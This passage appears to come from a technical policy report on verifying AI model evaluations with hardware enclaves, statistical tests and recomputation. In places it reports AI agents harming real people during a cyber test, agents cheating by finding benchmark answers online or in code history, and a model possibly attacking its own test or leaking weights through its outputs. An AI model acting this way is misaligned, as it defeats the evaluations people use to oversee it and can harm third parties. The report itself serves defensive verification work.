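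Google could also have switched the machine off. The danger to A is limited, because an interrupted test produces no score, and a developer who can't see the answers doesn't know which runs are going badly. A greater danger is that the developer tries many versions and publicises the best. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. In their protocol, code runs only when both sides approve it, so A could insist on approving each version separately.

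Trask and colleagues don't report Gemini's scores or the number of prompts. Their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from their own measurements. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a single H100 and haven't yet extended the method to models that need many servers. So the main achievement was getting a company and a foreign government's institute to each put something valuable into the same machine. The researchers name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, much as the 2024 pilot suggested. More governments may soon try the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research using the same software, PySyft.

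### What may leave the enclave

An enclave protects secrets only if someone also limits its output. If A's scoring program could send out anything, it could send out the weights. The Cambridge system releases only one aggregated result. A test of 400 right-or-wrong questions has 401 possible scores, so each score carries less than nine bits of information. GLM-5.1's weights would take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte each. A malicious scoring program that hid a piece of them in every score would need almost 700 billion runs to leak them all.

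A small secret could escape in one run, however. A program could report the model's number of layers as the number of correct answers, which is one reason the developer has to read the scoring code. Adding random noise to the result would also help. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that does this for recordings from a phone app. An enclave sorts transcripts by topic and releases only noisy counts, so nobody can infer much about a single recording. Noise of one or two questions would barely affect a score out of 400, but would make it harder to hide a message in the score.

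A single number may not give A enough information. Vals AI got two very different scores for Fable 5 depending on how it counted refusals, and a bare total would have hidden this. A should at least ask for separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. If the questions need written answers, someone has to grade them. A could put a grading model inside the enclave, but would then have to trust that model's judgement on, for example, whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

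A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows the evaluator receiving only aggregate metrics, but in the actual test AVERI chose to decrypt the model's outputs and have its staff score them. This was a small concession by Google, since any API customer can read Gemini's answers. Answers do reveal something about a model, and Schnabl and colleagues list theft through repeated prompting as a gap in their system. But an evaluator who collected enough activations could learn much more about how the model works. A developer who allowed A to inspect its model would therefore want strict limits on how many activations A could take away, even if it let A read all 400 answers.

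### Tests with tools and internet access

Each of the 400 questions needs only one exchange, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps, including running programs and reading web pages. Reading a web page requires sending data out of the enclave. If the agent searches for a phrase from one of A's questions, the search company learns the phrase. An open connection also gives hidden code, or the model itself, a way to send the weights out.

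Agents can also do harm outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reviews its response to an incident in which agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October.

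Real-time monitoring conflicts with sealing. If the developer monitors the run, it sees the test. If A monitors it through a live transcript, the enclave releases far more than a score. AISI capped each attempt at The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Even if the model wrote every token and each carried 17 bits of stolen data, one attempt would leak only about 210 megabytes, and copying a model the size of GLM-5.1 would take about 3,500 attempts. A developer could therefore reasonably let A watch a limited number of runs, although smaller secrets, such as the model's hidden instructions, could still easily leak in those runs.

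A cyber test doesn't necessarily need the open internet. A could keep the simulated company network on its own servers and connect it to the enclave through an encrypted link that leads nowhere else. A would then see every command without exposing any to the developer. This would be less realistic than giving the agent web access, but it would prevent some cheating. NIST cites a case where blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered a model's performance by about 15%, presumably because it could no longer look up answers. Other agents found the solutions to programming tasks in the history of the code they were supposed to repair. Sealing the hardware wouldn't have prevented this, and an auditor who saw only the score wouldn't have noticed it.

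Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain a model that attacks its own test. They suggest that if the model altered its weights or the surrounding software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This would require software that keeps measuring during the test, because ordinary attestation covers only startup.

### Checking the model on sale

A hash identifies the file that answered A's questions, but A relies on the developer to say which model that file is. The developer could load a tamer version and claim it is the model it sells in A. The enclave would still test that version and sign the results. A can detect the substitution only by comparing the hash with that of the model its citizens use.

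The third stage of the Cambridge system makes this comparison. Before serving customers, an enclave downloads the audit record from the public log and includes it in its own attestation. The developer then loads the weights, and the enclave shuts down if their hash doesn't match the record. A customer who sends prompt *p* gets back an answer *x* and a signed record:

Sign_AK(*m*′ ‖ H(*W*) ‖ *p* ‖ *x* ‖ *R*)

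Here *m*′ is the measurement of the enclave that serves customers, and the other symbols are the same as before. The customer looks up H(*W*) in the public log to confirm that the answer came from the model that passed the audit. If the answer turns out to be a working recipe for a toxin, the customer can give the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

This works only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves. WhatsApp already does this for features such as message summaries, using AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for serving models in commercially available enclaves, which its developers tested with a version of Llama 3. A check may not be possible yet for Gemini, because Google normally runs it on TPUs, which lacked confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote about them. Trask and colleagues describe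 no way for a customer to confirm that the Gemini model in the August test is the one Google serves to the public.

The hash also has to cover more than the weights. A record of the weights alone would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure all critical data and never to trust data that the enclave hasn't measured. In A's case, the critical data includes the filters, the hidden instructions before each prompt, and settings such as the level of compression. A filter loaded after the measurement could change the answers to all 400 questions without changing the hash.

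Every update changes the hash too, even one customers would never notice. A would then have to repeat the test or accept a gap in its evidence. Repeating it could be fairly easy if only the weights have changed, because both sides have already approved the code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes automated tests at regular intervals during training, with proof that they took place. A could make a similar arrangement for each new release, but the developer would have to agree to load every version into the enclave before selling it.

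## Physical access and vendor control as limits of hardware trust

Attestation from a sealed machine in Malaysia depends on two assumptions: that nobody has tampered with the server, and that the company that made the chip is honest and under no pressure from its government. Designers of these systems usually state these assumptions. *PAL\*M*, for instance, treats Intel's and Nvidia's hardware as trusted and leaves physical attacks out of scope. A bank renting servers from a large cloud company can reasonably accept these assumptions, but they are harder for country A to accept because country C can send people into the building and country B can give orders to the chip company.

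### Cheap attacks on sealed servers

In September and October 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on server enclaves. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. Each requires brief physical access, a cheap device and control of the server's software, which an operator already has.

| Attack | Products | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
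| WireTap | Intel SGX on older servers | About $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older servers | Under $50 | Access to protected data on Intel, and hidden backdoors on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on newer servers | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys, and secret keys from a sealed AMD machine |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on newer servers | $159 | On TDX, the contents of sealed machines and forged attestations |

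The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025), and those for TEE.fail and DDRop from the researchers.

TEE.fail is especially worrying for AI tests because it also bypassed Nvidia's protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took a key from a machine that had Intel's highest trust status, which let them sign an attestation for any software on any processor. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran programs without protection while passing Nvidia's check. If an operator in C did this, A would send its 400 questions, and the developer its weights, to a machine the operator could read. The operator could then report any score it chose.

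Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives the time needed as three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives it as about 15 minutes.

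In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that let them read a sealed machine's memory and leave the machine running with its attestation unchanged. They could also make a machine with a backdoor pass as a trusted one. Intel TDX's optional stronger mode prevents the reading but not the forgery. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers regard the attack as the first of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

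Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products don't promise protection against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigation. Arm, another chip designer, took the same position on Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't fix the memory encryption on current processors. A server that is vulnerable today will therefore probably stay vulnerable until someone replaces it.

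The vendors' position is consistent, since AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP already treated physical attacks as out of scope. But it leaves A unprotected against the people it has most reason to worry about, who can physically attack the hardware.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In April 2026, researchers described Fabricked, a software attack on SEV-SNP that a malicious cloud company could carry out remotely. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time, gave full access to a sealed machine's memory and could forge attestations. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software attack with similar results. Unlike physical attacks, these are attacks AMD says SEV-SNP prevents, and vendors can usually patch such flaws. A should therefore refuse any machine whose attestation shows outdated firmware.

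### Who guards the building

According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. To attach a device to a running server, someone would have to get it past all of these, probably with help from colleagues who might reveal the plan. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, as arguing that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers because a single whistleblower could ruin it.

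This argument is weaker if a state owns the building. The guards may answer to the ministry that wants the evaluation questions, and a technician who reports the theft could go to prison. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government among the ways an attacker could reach a server. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind the Battering RAM attack, mentioned large-scale government surveillance and said the attack would leave no trace. Even before these attacks, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips could protect an evaluation from a well-resourced state.

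Host states also differ in their motives. Malaysia earns money from foreign data centres and could lose investment if its officials tampered with one. A state that expects to fight A, or that is building its own frontier model, would gain more from tampering. The model's weights are probably worth more to a host than the test questions, so the developer may have more reason than A to refuse a particular building. Changing the score would benefit C only if it cared whether the model passed.

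One common response to TEE.fail has been to check where a server is, but standard attestation often doesn't show this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation gives no information about a machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found a customer could verify a genuine server but end up encrypting data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

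Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies, which some blockchain projects are adopting. A customer can require proof that the server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has also published a scheme in which the operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its care. These checks would make it harder for an operator to redirect A's questions to a tampered machine elsewhere, but they do little against C, because a machine that C's agents have opened would still be in the right building, with its processor on the approved list.

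### What the chip company controls

Even if nobody has touched the server, A depends on the hardware vendor in four ways, each of which B could try to exploit.

| What the vendor controls | What B could order | What A might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing keys | A valid attestation for an unprotected machine | Nothing |
| Firmware updates | An update that weakens the protection | A new firmware version, but not what it does |
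| Revocation | Cancelling a good machine's certificate, or keeping a bad one's valid | A test that suddenly fails, or nothing |
| Verification service | A "pass" for a machine that should fail | Nothing, unless A also runs its own checks |

The signing keys matter most. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that anyone who obtains a chip's private key can forge its attestations. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that anyone who can certify new keys can forge attestations without a chip. The vendor could create a key, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and use it to sign any measurement.

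Vendors may also keep a copy of each chip's key. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly do but admits this is speculation. The post suggests that the US government could obtain the keys with a national security letter, a secret demand for records. Those letters mainly cover account and billing information, so the government would probably need another legal power. The CLOUD Act doesn't authorize forging an attestation. The closest precedent is the court order the FBI obtained against Apple in 2016, which no higher court reviewed. There is no well-documented case of a chip company signing a false attestation for a government.

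Firmware updates can remove a protection without anyone intending espionage. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an AMD update had silently turned off memory encryption on some consumer processors, though the feature still worked on AMD's professional models. Four days later, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported that AMD would restore it in July after user feedback. Users had to discover for themselves that the feature was gone. The affected processors weren't the server chips that A would use, and nothing suggests that a government was involved.

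Vendors also decide how long to keep offering a product. Intel plans to drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids generation of server processors and rely on TDX, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A government that had built its tests around SGX would have to rebuild and recheck them.

A server that needs attestations from both Intel and Nvidia, like the one Asad and Grunseid describe, gives both companies this kind of power.

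### China's dispute with Nvidia

Chinese officials have raised similar worries about American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to meet US export limits. The agency cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

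Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any because hackers could exploit them.

The public exchange didn't settle the question. China offered no proof, and outsiders couldn't fully check Nvidia's denial because much of the firmware is closed. The summons may also have had a commercial purpose, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

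The leading US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties sponsored a House version. As introduced, the act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips covered by export controls. Both bills will lapse if neither has become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers can choose to install.

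Location checks could help A detect a redirected connection. But if B's law required these checks, A would have to trust one more vendor-controlled function that it might not be able to inspect.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain spent years trying to check a foreign vendor's products through a centre that the vendor owned and funded. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Its staff examined the hardware, software and source code of equipment that Huawei sold to British telecoms networks. They had British security clearances, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, oversaw them. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official assessed the centre's work.

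In its 2018 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. One reason was that the centre couldn't show that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for compiling software was complex and hard to repeat, so the centre couldn't reliably turn the source into the same file that Huawei had shipped, as it could have with reproducible builds.

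The 2019 report found deeper problems with Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, an encryption library, so it was hard to be sure that a security fix had reached them all. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board still gave only limited assurance, as before. Huawei had not yet shown that it could fix its processes, so the board couldn't be confident that the company's future products would be manageable.

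In July 2020 Britain told its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could manage the risks of products Huawei redesigned as a result.

The Banbury centre had physical products, source code and years to study them, whereas A would get a signed measurement and no source code for much of the firmware. A would have less software to check, because the security software on a chip is much shorter than the software that runs a phone network. But without reproducible firmware from Intel and Nvidia, A would face the same problem as the centre.

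### Chinese enclaves as an alternative

A government that distrusts American vendors could use a Chinese root of trust. Hygon, a Chinese processor company, sells server chips with an enclave technology called CSV (China Secure Virtualization). CSV resembles AMD's sealed virtual machines, uses Chinese encryption standards and has certificates that lead back to Hygon. Huawei researchers have also published a design for confidential computing on the company's Ascend AI chips.

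Hygon's certificates don't depend on an American company's approval, which would help A if it feared only the United States. But Hygon is subject to China's National Intelligence Law, and an American developer would be unlikely to load secret weights onto Hygon's chips, even if US export rules allowed it. Hygon based its early processors on technology that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, so AMD's and Hygon's products may share some weaknesses.

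When a model's weights are published, repeating an evaluation in a Chinese enclave could provide a useful check on the result from an American one. If the two machines gave matching scores, a forger would have had to compromise both.

### Seals and open chips

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for international verification should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do, rather than make it impossible. Scher and Thiergart describe a more aggressive option, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects an intruder. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower timetable for security functions built into the chips themselves, with 18 months to four years of development and then another four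 years before enough chips had them.

Some physical protection is already on sale, or soon will be. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports AMD's November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant Versal chips. They are meant for devices outside data centres, so they won't run the largest models. But their existence suggests that AMD refuses to cover physical attacks on its servers partly for commercial reasons.

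A seal that only reveals tampering protects the score better than it protects the secret test questions. If A's inspectors find a broken seal after the test, A can throw out the result, but it can't undo a leak of the questions. The inspectors also have to examine the server before they seal it, because someone could have added a device during shipping. A would also need a say in who makes the seal. Arms-control negotiators have faced this issue with equipment built by two sides.

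Open chip designs address distrust of the vendor. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose designs for a chip's security components anyone can inspect, and notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks already use some open designs. A could check such a design for a hidden backdoor, but it would still need to know that the factory had made the chip to that design. This is the Banbury centre's problem applied to hardware. An auditor could watch the manufacturing, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor. The GPU's own design would also remain closed.

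The keys are easier to share. A's and B's representatives could each certify a separate key in the same chip, and A could accept only statements signed with both, so B's vendor couldn't forge one alone. A chip can also derive its key from tiny physical differences in its silicon, so the vendor wouldn't need to put one in. The Ritual engineer's post mentions a four-year research programme to build such a signing chip, so A can't count on having one soon.

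### Running the test on several vendors' hardware

A could also run the same test on three platforms and accept the score only if all three agree. Suppose an attacker has probability *p* of compromising each platform, and a compromise of one makes the others no more likely. With *n* platforms,

P(forged score accepted) = *p*ⁿ

P(secrets leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The second formula follows because the secrets stay safe only if every platform does. With *p* = 0.1, the results are:

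| Platforms | Forged score accepted | Secrets leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Going from one platform to three makes a forged score 100 times less likely to succeed, but it nearly triples the risk of a leak. A compromised platform could also spoil the test by reporting a different score. If A accepted any two matching scores instead, one compromised platform couldn't spoil the test, but the probability of a successful forgery would rise to 0.028. A would also need to allow for small differences between scores from uncompromised machines.

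A can reduce the leak by splitting the questions. If every platform gets all 400, A should expect to lose about 108 (0.271 × 400). If each platform gets a different third, the expected loss falls to 40, but no answer is checked on another platform. The developer can't easily split its model the same way, since each platform needs all of it. The Ritual engineer's post mentions cryptographic methods that divide a secret among several machines, but these methods slow the work down.

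These calculations depend on the platforms failing independently. But the main vendors are all subject to US authority, and an Intel server and an AMD server would often use the same Nvidia GPUs. Gloria Z warns that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for a treaty.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that B secretly orders all three vendors to cooperate, and that each platform's overall risk is still 0.1. If B gives no such order, each platform must then have a risk of about 0.053 from other causes. The probability of a successful forgery is

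0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is about 50 times the risk with independent platforms, and almost all of it comes from B's order. If B's order were the only danger and had a probability of 0.1, the forgery risk would also be 0.1, and the three platforms A paid for would protect it from forgery no better than one.

Keeping all three machines in one data centre in C can cause the same problem, because DDRop affects both Intel and AMD servers and a single team could tamper with all of them during one visit. A would do better to put them in different countries, with at least one vendor outside B's control. That would make a false score much harder to arrange, but every extra country and vendor would be another possible source of a leak, so the design that best prevents forgery could also be the one most likely to expose A's 400 secret questions.

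## Checking results by statistics, re-running and proof

A sealed machine signs its own results, and that signature is only as trustworthy as the chip company behind it. Country A can also check the answers without relying on the signature, by comparing them with the genuine model's answers, repeating some of the work on a trusted machine, or asking for a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced them.

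### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many answers. One odd answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but several hundred show a pattern. A two-sample test compares a set of answers from a reference copy of the model with a set from the API, and estimates whether one source could have produced both.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, based their test on *k*, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. The gap between reference *P* and API *Q* is then

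*D* = (average *k* within *P*) + (average *k* within *Q*) − 2 × (average *k* between *P* and *Q*)

If *P* and *Q* are the same model, answers should agree across the two sets about as often as within them, and *D* will be close to zero. To check whether a larger *D* could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* as large as the original, the tester flags the API. When *P* and *Q* are the same model, the tester therefore has about a 5% chance of flagging the API by mistake.

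Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 short prompts from Wikipedia. The median detection rate was 77.4% for models that they had compressed or watermarked. They detected every swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Those 11 providers weren't necessarily dishonest, since an undisclosed setting or a bug can also change the answers.

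A provider can make a swap harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the original. With 20% of the answers replaced, the test did no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks also did little to distinguish the models. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a compressed version scored 77.8%.

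A newer method from TokenRhythm Technologies, *API-TAIL* (2026), is much better at finding partial swaps. The tester runs the claimed model at home and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the API:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprise under the model's predicted probabilities at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Answers from the genuine model should mostly have a *z* near zero. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the tester first adjusts for a common shift. The tester then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares that count with the genuine model's counts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

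With 200 requests and 10% of the answers swapped, the method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, caught none of the main swaps when the researchers adjusted them to allow for the same range of honest settings. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with its default settings, the new method never caught the swap with 10% of the answers swapped and caught it only 7% of the time with 25% swapped.

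That failure is a problem for A, because a developer trying to hide a capability would probably substitute a closely related model for the real one. Gao and colleagues did detect light retraining more than half the time, even on prompts unrelated to the new training data, but in their experiment the retrained model wrote every answer.

These tests also need a reference. For a model with published weights, A can run its own copy. For a closed model, A could save answers from the API and compare them with later ones, which would reveal a change but not a model that was wrong from the start. A better reference would be a few hundred ordinary answers from a double-blind evaluation, if the developer let them out of the enclave. A could then test whether the developer's public API behaves like the model in the enclave.

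### When the operator recognises the test

Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions. It sends the matches to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The tester sees only genuine answers, so collecting more of them doesn't reveal the substitution.

A developer hiding dangerous knowledge would answer ordinary prompts with the genuine model and send questions about pathogens to a weakened one. If A checked the API with 200 everyday prompts, the API's answers would match the genuine model's because the same model wrote both. A could run the statistical test on its biosecurity questions instead, but it would need the genuine model's answers for comparison, and if it had those, it wouldn't need the API.

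A can make itself harder to recognise by buying access through ordinary accounts and mixing its questions with routine requests. This hides who is asking, but a virology filter would still find the questions. Log probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to candidate words, give a stronger signal than text alone, but the provider chooses whether to release them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered the top 20 at each step and Anthropic offered none. A provider could also return genuine values only when it suspected an audit.

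Statistical tests are therefore most useful for catching a company that cuts costs across all its customers, and least useful against one that has singled out A.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation gives stronger evidence because it checks particular answers. It has four steps:

1. Before the test, the operator gives A a hash of the weights and a description of the software and settings.
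2. For each question, the operator records the input, the answer and the settings, and sends A a hash of the record.
3. Once A has all the hashes, it chooses some records at random.
4. The operator supplies those records and the weights to a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks them against the hashes, repeats the work and reports whether the answers match.

A reveals its choices only after the operator has supplied the hashes. If the operator knew A's choices in advance, it could run those questions honestly and alter the rest. The hashes stop it from rewriting a record after learning that A has chosen it.

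If the operator altered a fraction *f* of the answers, the probability that *n* random checks all miss the alterations is

P(miss) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.02 and *n* = 200, the chance that A finds no altered answers is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, A needs roughly 3/*f* checks, which is 150 if the operator altered 2% of the answers and 3,000 if it altered 0.1%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a service with billions of answers needs about as many checks as one with a few hundred thousand.

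In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers a sample of 3,200 requests of about 6,000 tokens each. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, the sample would have a 96% chance of exposing it. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, about three ordinary processors could do the basic arithmetic needed to repeat the sample in a day, but imitating a GPU would probably raise that number to at least 30.

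For a test of only 400 questions, A should repeat all of them. If one answer was altered, *f* = 0.0025, and 200 checks would miss it about half the time. That is too risky if the original answer contained a working recipe.

Checking a random sample of steps also works poorly for AI agents. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the operator alters one, making the agent give up on a promising attack. Every later step may be a genuine response to the altered one, so only the altered step would fail a check, and 200 random checks would miss it 98% of the time. A would have to check the whole run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the checker already has the text and can process many tokens at once.

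Recomputation covers only the work that the operator declares. Inspectors would need separate evidence that nothing else ran on the servers. This could include hashes of all traffic entering and leaving the cluster, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording with network taps.

### Why honest runs differ

Large language models often give different answers when the same calculation is repeated. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token. When Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

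Re-running a model on the same prompt can give a different answer because of rounding. A chip stores each number with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the chip rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

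To prevent one changed word from spoiling the comparison, the checker gives the model the question and the operator's answer, and asks at each point which token it would have chosen next. The checker also needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. In the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software picks the token *i* with the highest value of

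*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is random noise generated from the seed and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. If the checker would have picked token *v* and the operator claims token *c*, the discrepancy is *z*ᵥ − *z*꜀. It is zero when the tokens match, small when they were nearly tied, and large when the operator's choice makes little sense for that model.

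More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues could identify a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens by averaging the discrepancies. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The checker has to set a tolerance from honest runs, and a tolerance wide enough for several types of GPU lets more changes go undetected. For one of the three models, allowing for two GPU types made the basic method miss a small change in temperature and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. The method caught both when the checker used the same setup as the provider, and a different way of combining the scores also helped.

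Tolerating rounding differences lets a dishonest operator alter some answers undetected. If 2% of A's 400 questions had one-letter answers that were nearly tied, the operator could choose the wrong letter for all eight, lowering the score by up to two percentage points, and each choice would look like rounding. A should choose the random seed, because otherwise the developer could try hundreds of seeds, keep the least alarming answer and pass the check perfectly.

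Another approach compares the numbers computed inside the model instead of its words. The operator saves a compressed fingerprint of these numbers, and the checker recalculates it. Using this method, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect that a model had been compressed to 4 bits. But the fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, so an operator could write a refusal itself and get a valid fingerprint by running it through the genuine model. To catch this, A would also have to check how the software chose each token.

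### The cost of exact repeatability

A checker doesn't need to allow for differences between runs if every run gives exactly the same result. *EigenAI* (2026) makes results identical by fixing the chip type, software versions and random seeds, and by using calculation routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the chip handles together. Users accept each answer by default, and anyone who disputes one can have it re-run.

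Developers can object that such routines slow down the service. Cankaya cites a 2025 version from Thinking Machines Lab that reduced output by about 20%, but also DeepSeek's report that the routines for its V4 models have minimal overhead. The slowdown could still be a problem for a company that serves millions of customers on older software, but even a 20% slowdown is no reason to refuse to use the routines for a test of 400 questions.

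Cankaya's solution avoids most of the slowdown by recording the conditions instead of standardising them. Using Nvidia chips and unmodified software, he got identical results when he fixed the chip model, the weights, the software versions, the way the model was split across chips and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A few compressed models still gave varying results because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

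He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. In one part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared. With this program, A could check some work without buying the operator's type of chip. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. It also can't imitate some Nvidia routines that newer chips occasionally use for texts under 250 tokens, and many multiple-choice questions are that short. For a leading model, A would probably need the same chips as the operator and the developer's serving software, which the developer may want to keep secret.

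A software fault could also cause a mismatch. Anthropic once had a bug that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, and it went unnoticed for weeks. A and the developer should agree before the test on how to investigate a failed check, because a fault could otherwise lead to an accusation of fraud.

### Where the trusted machine could stand

The machine that repeats the work needs the test questions and the model's weights. If that machine were in country A, the developer would have to send its weights there, and A could then run the whole test itself. So recomputation at home makes sense mainly for published models. A government with few chips could rent a large cluster abroad, run a published model on it, and repeat a small sample of the work on its own machines.

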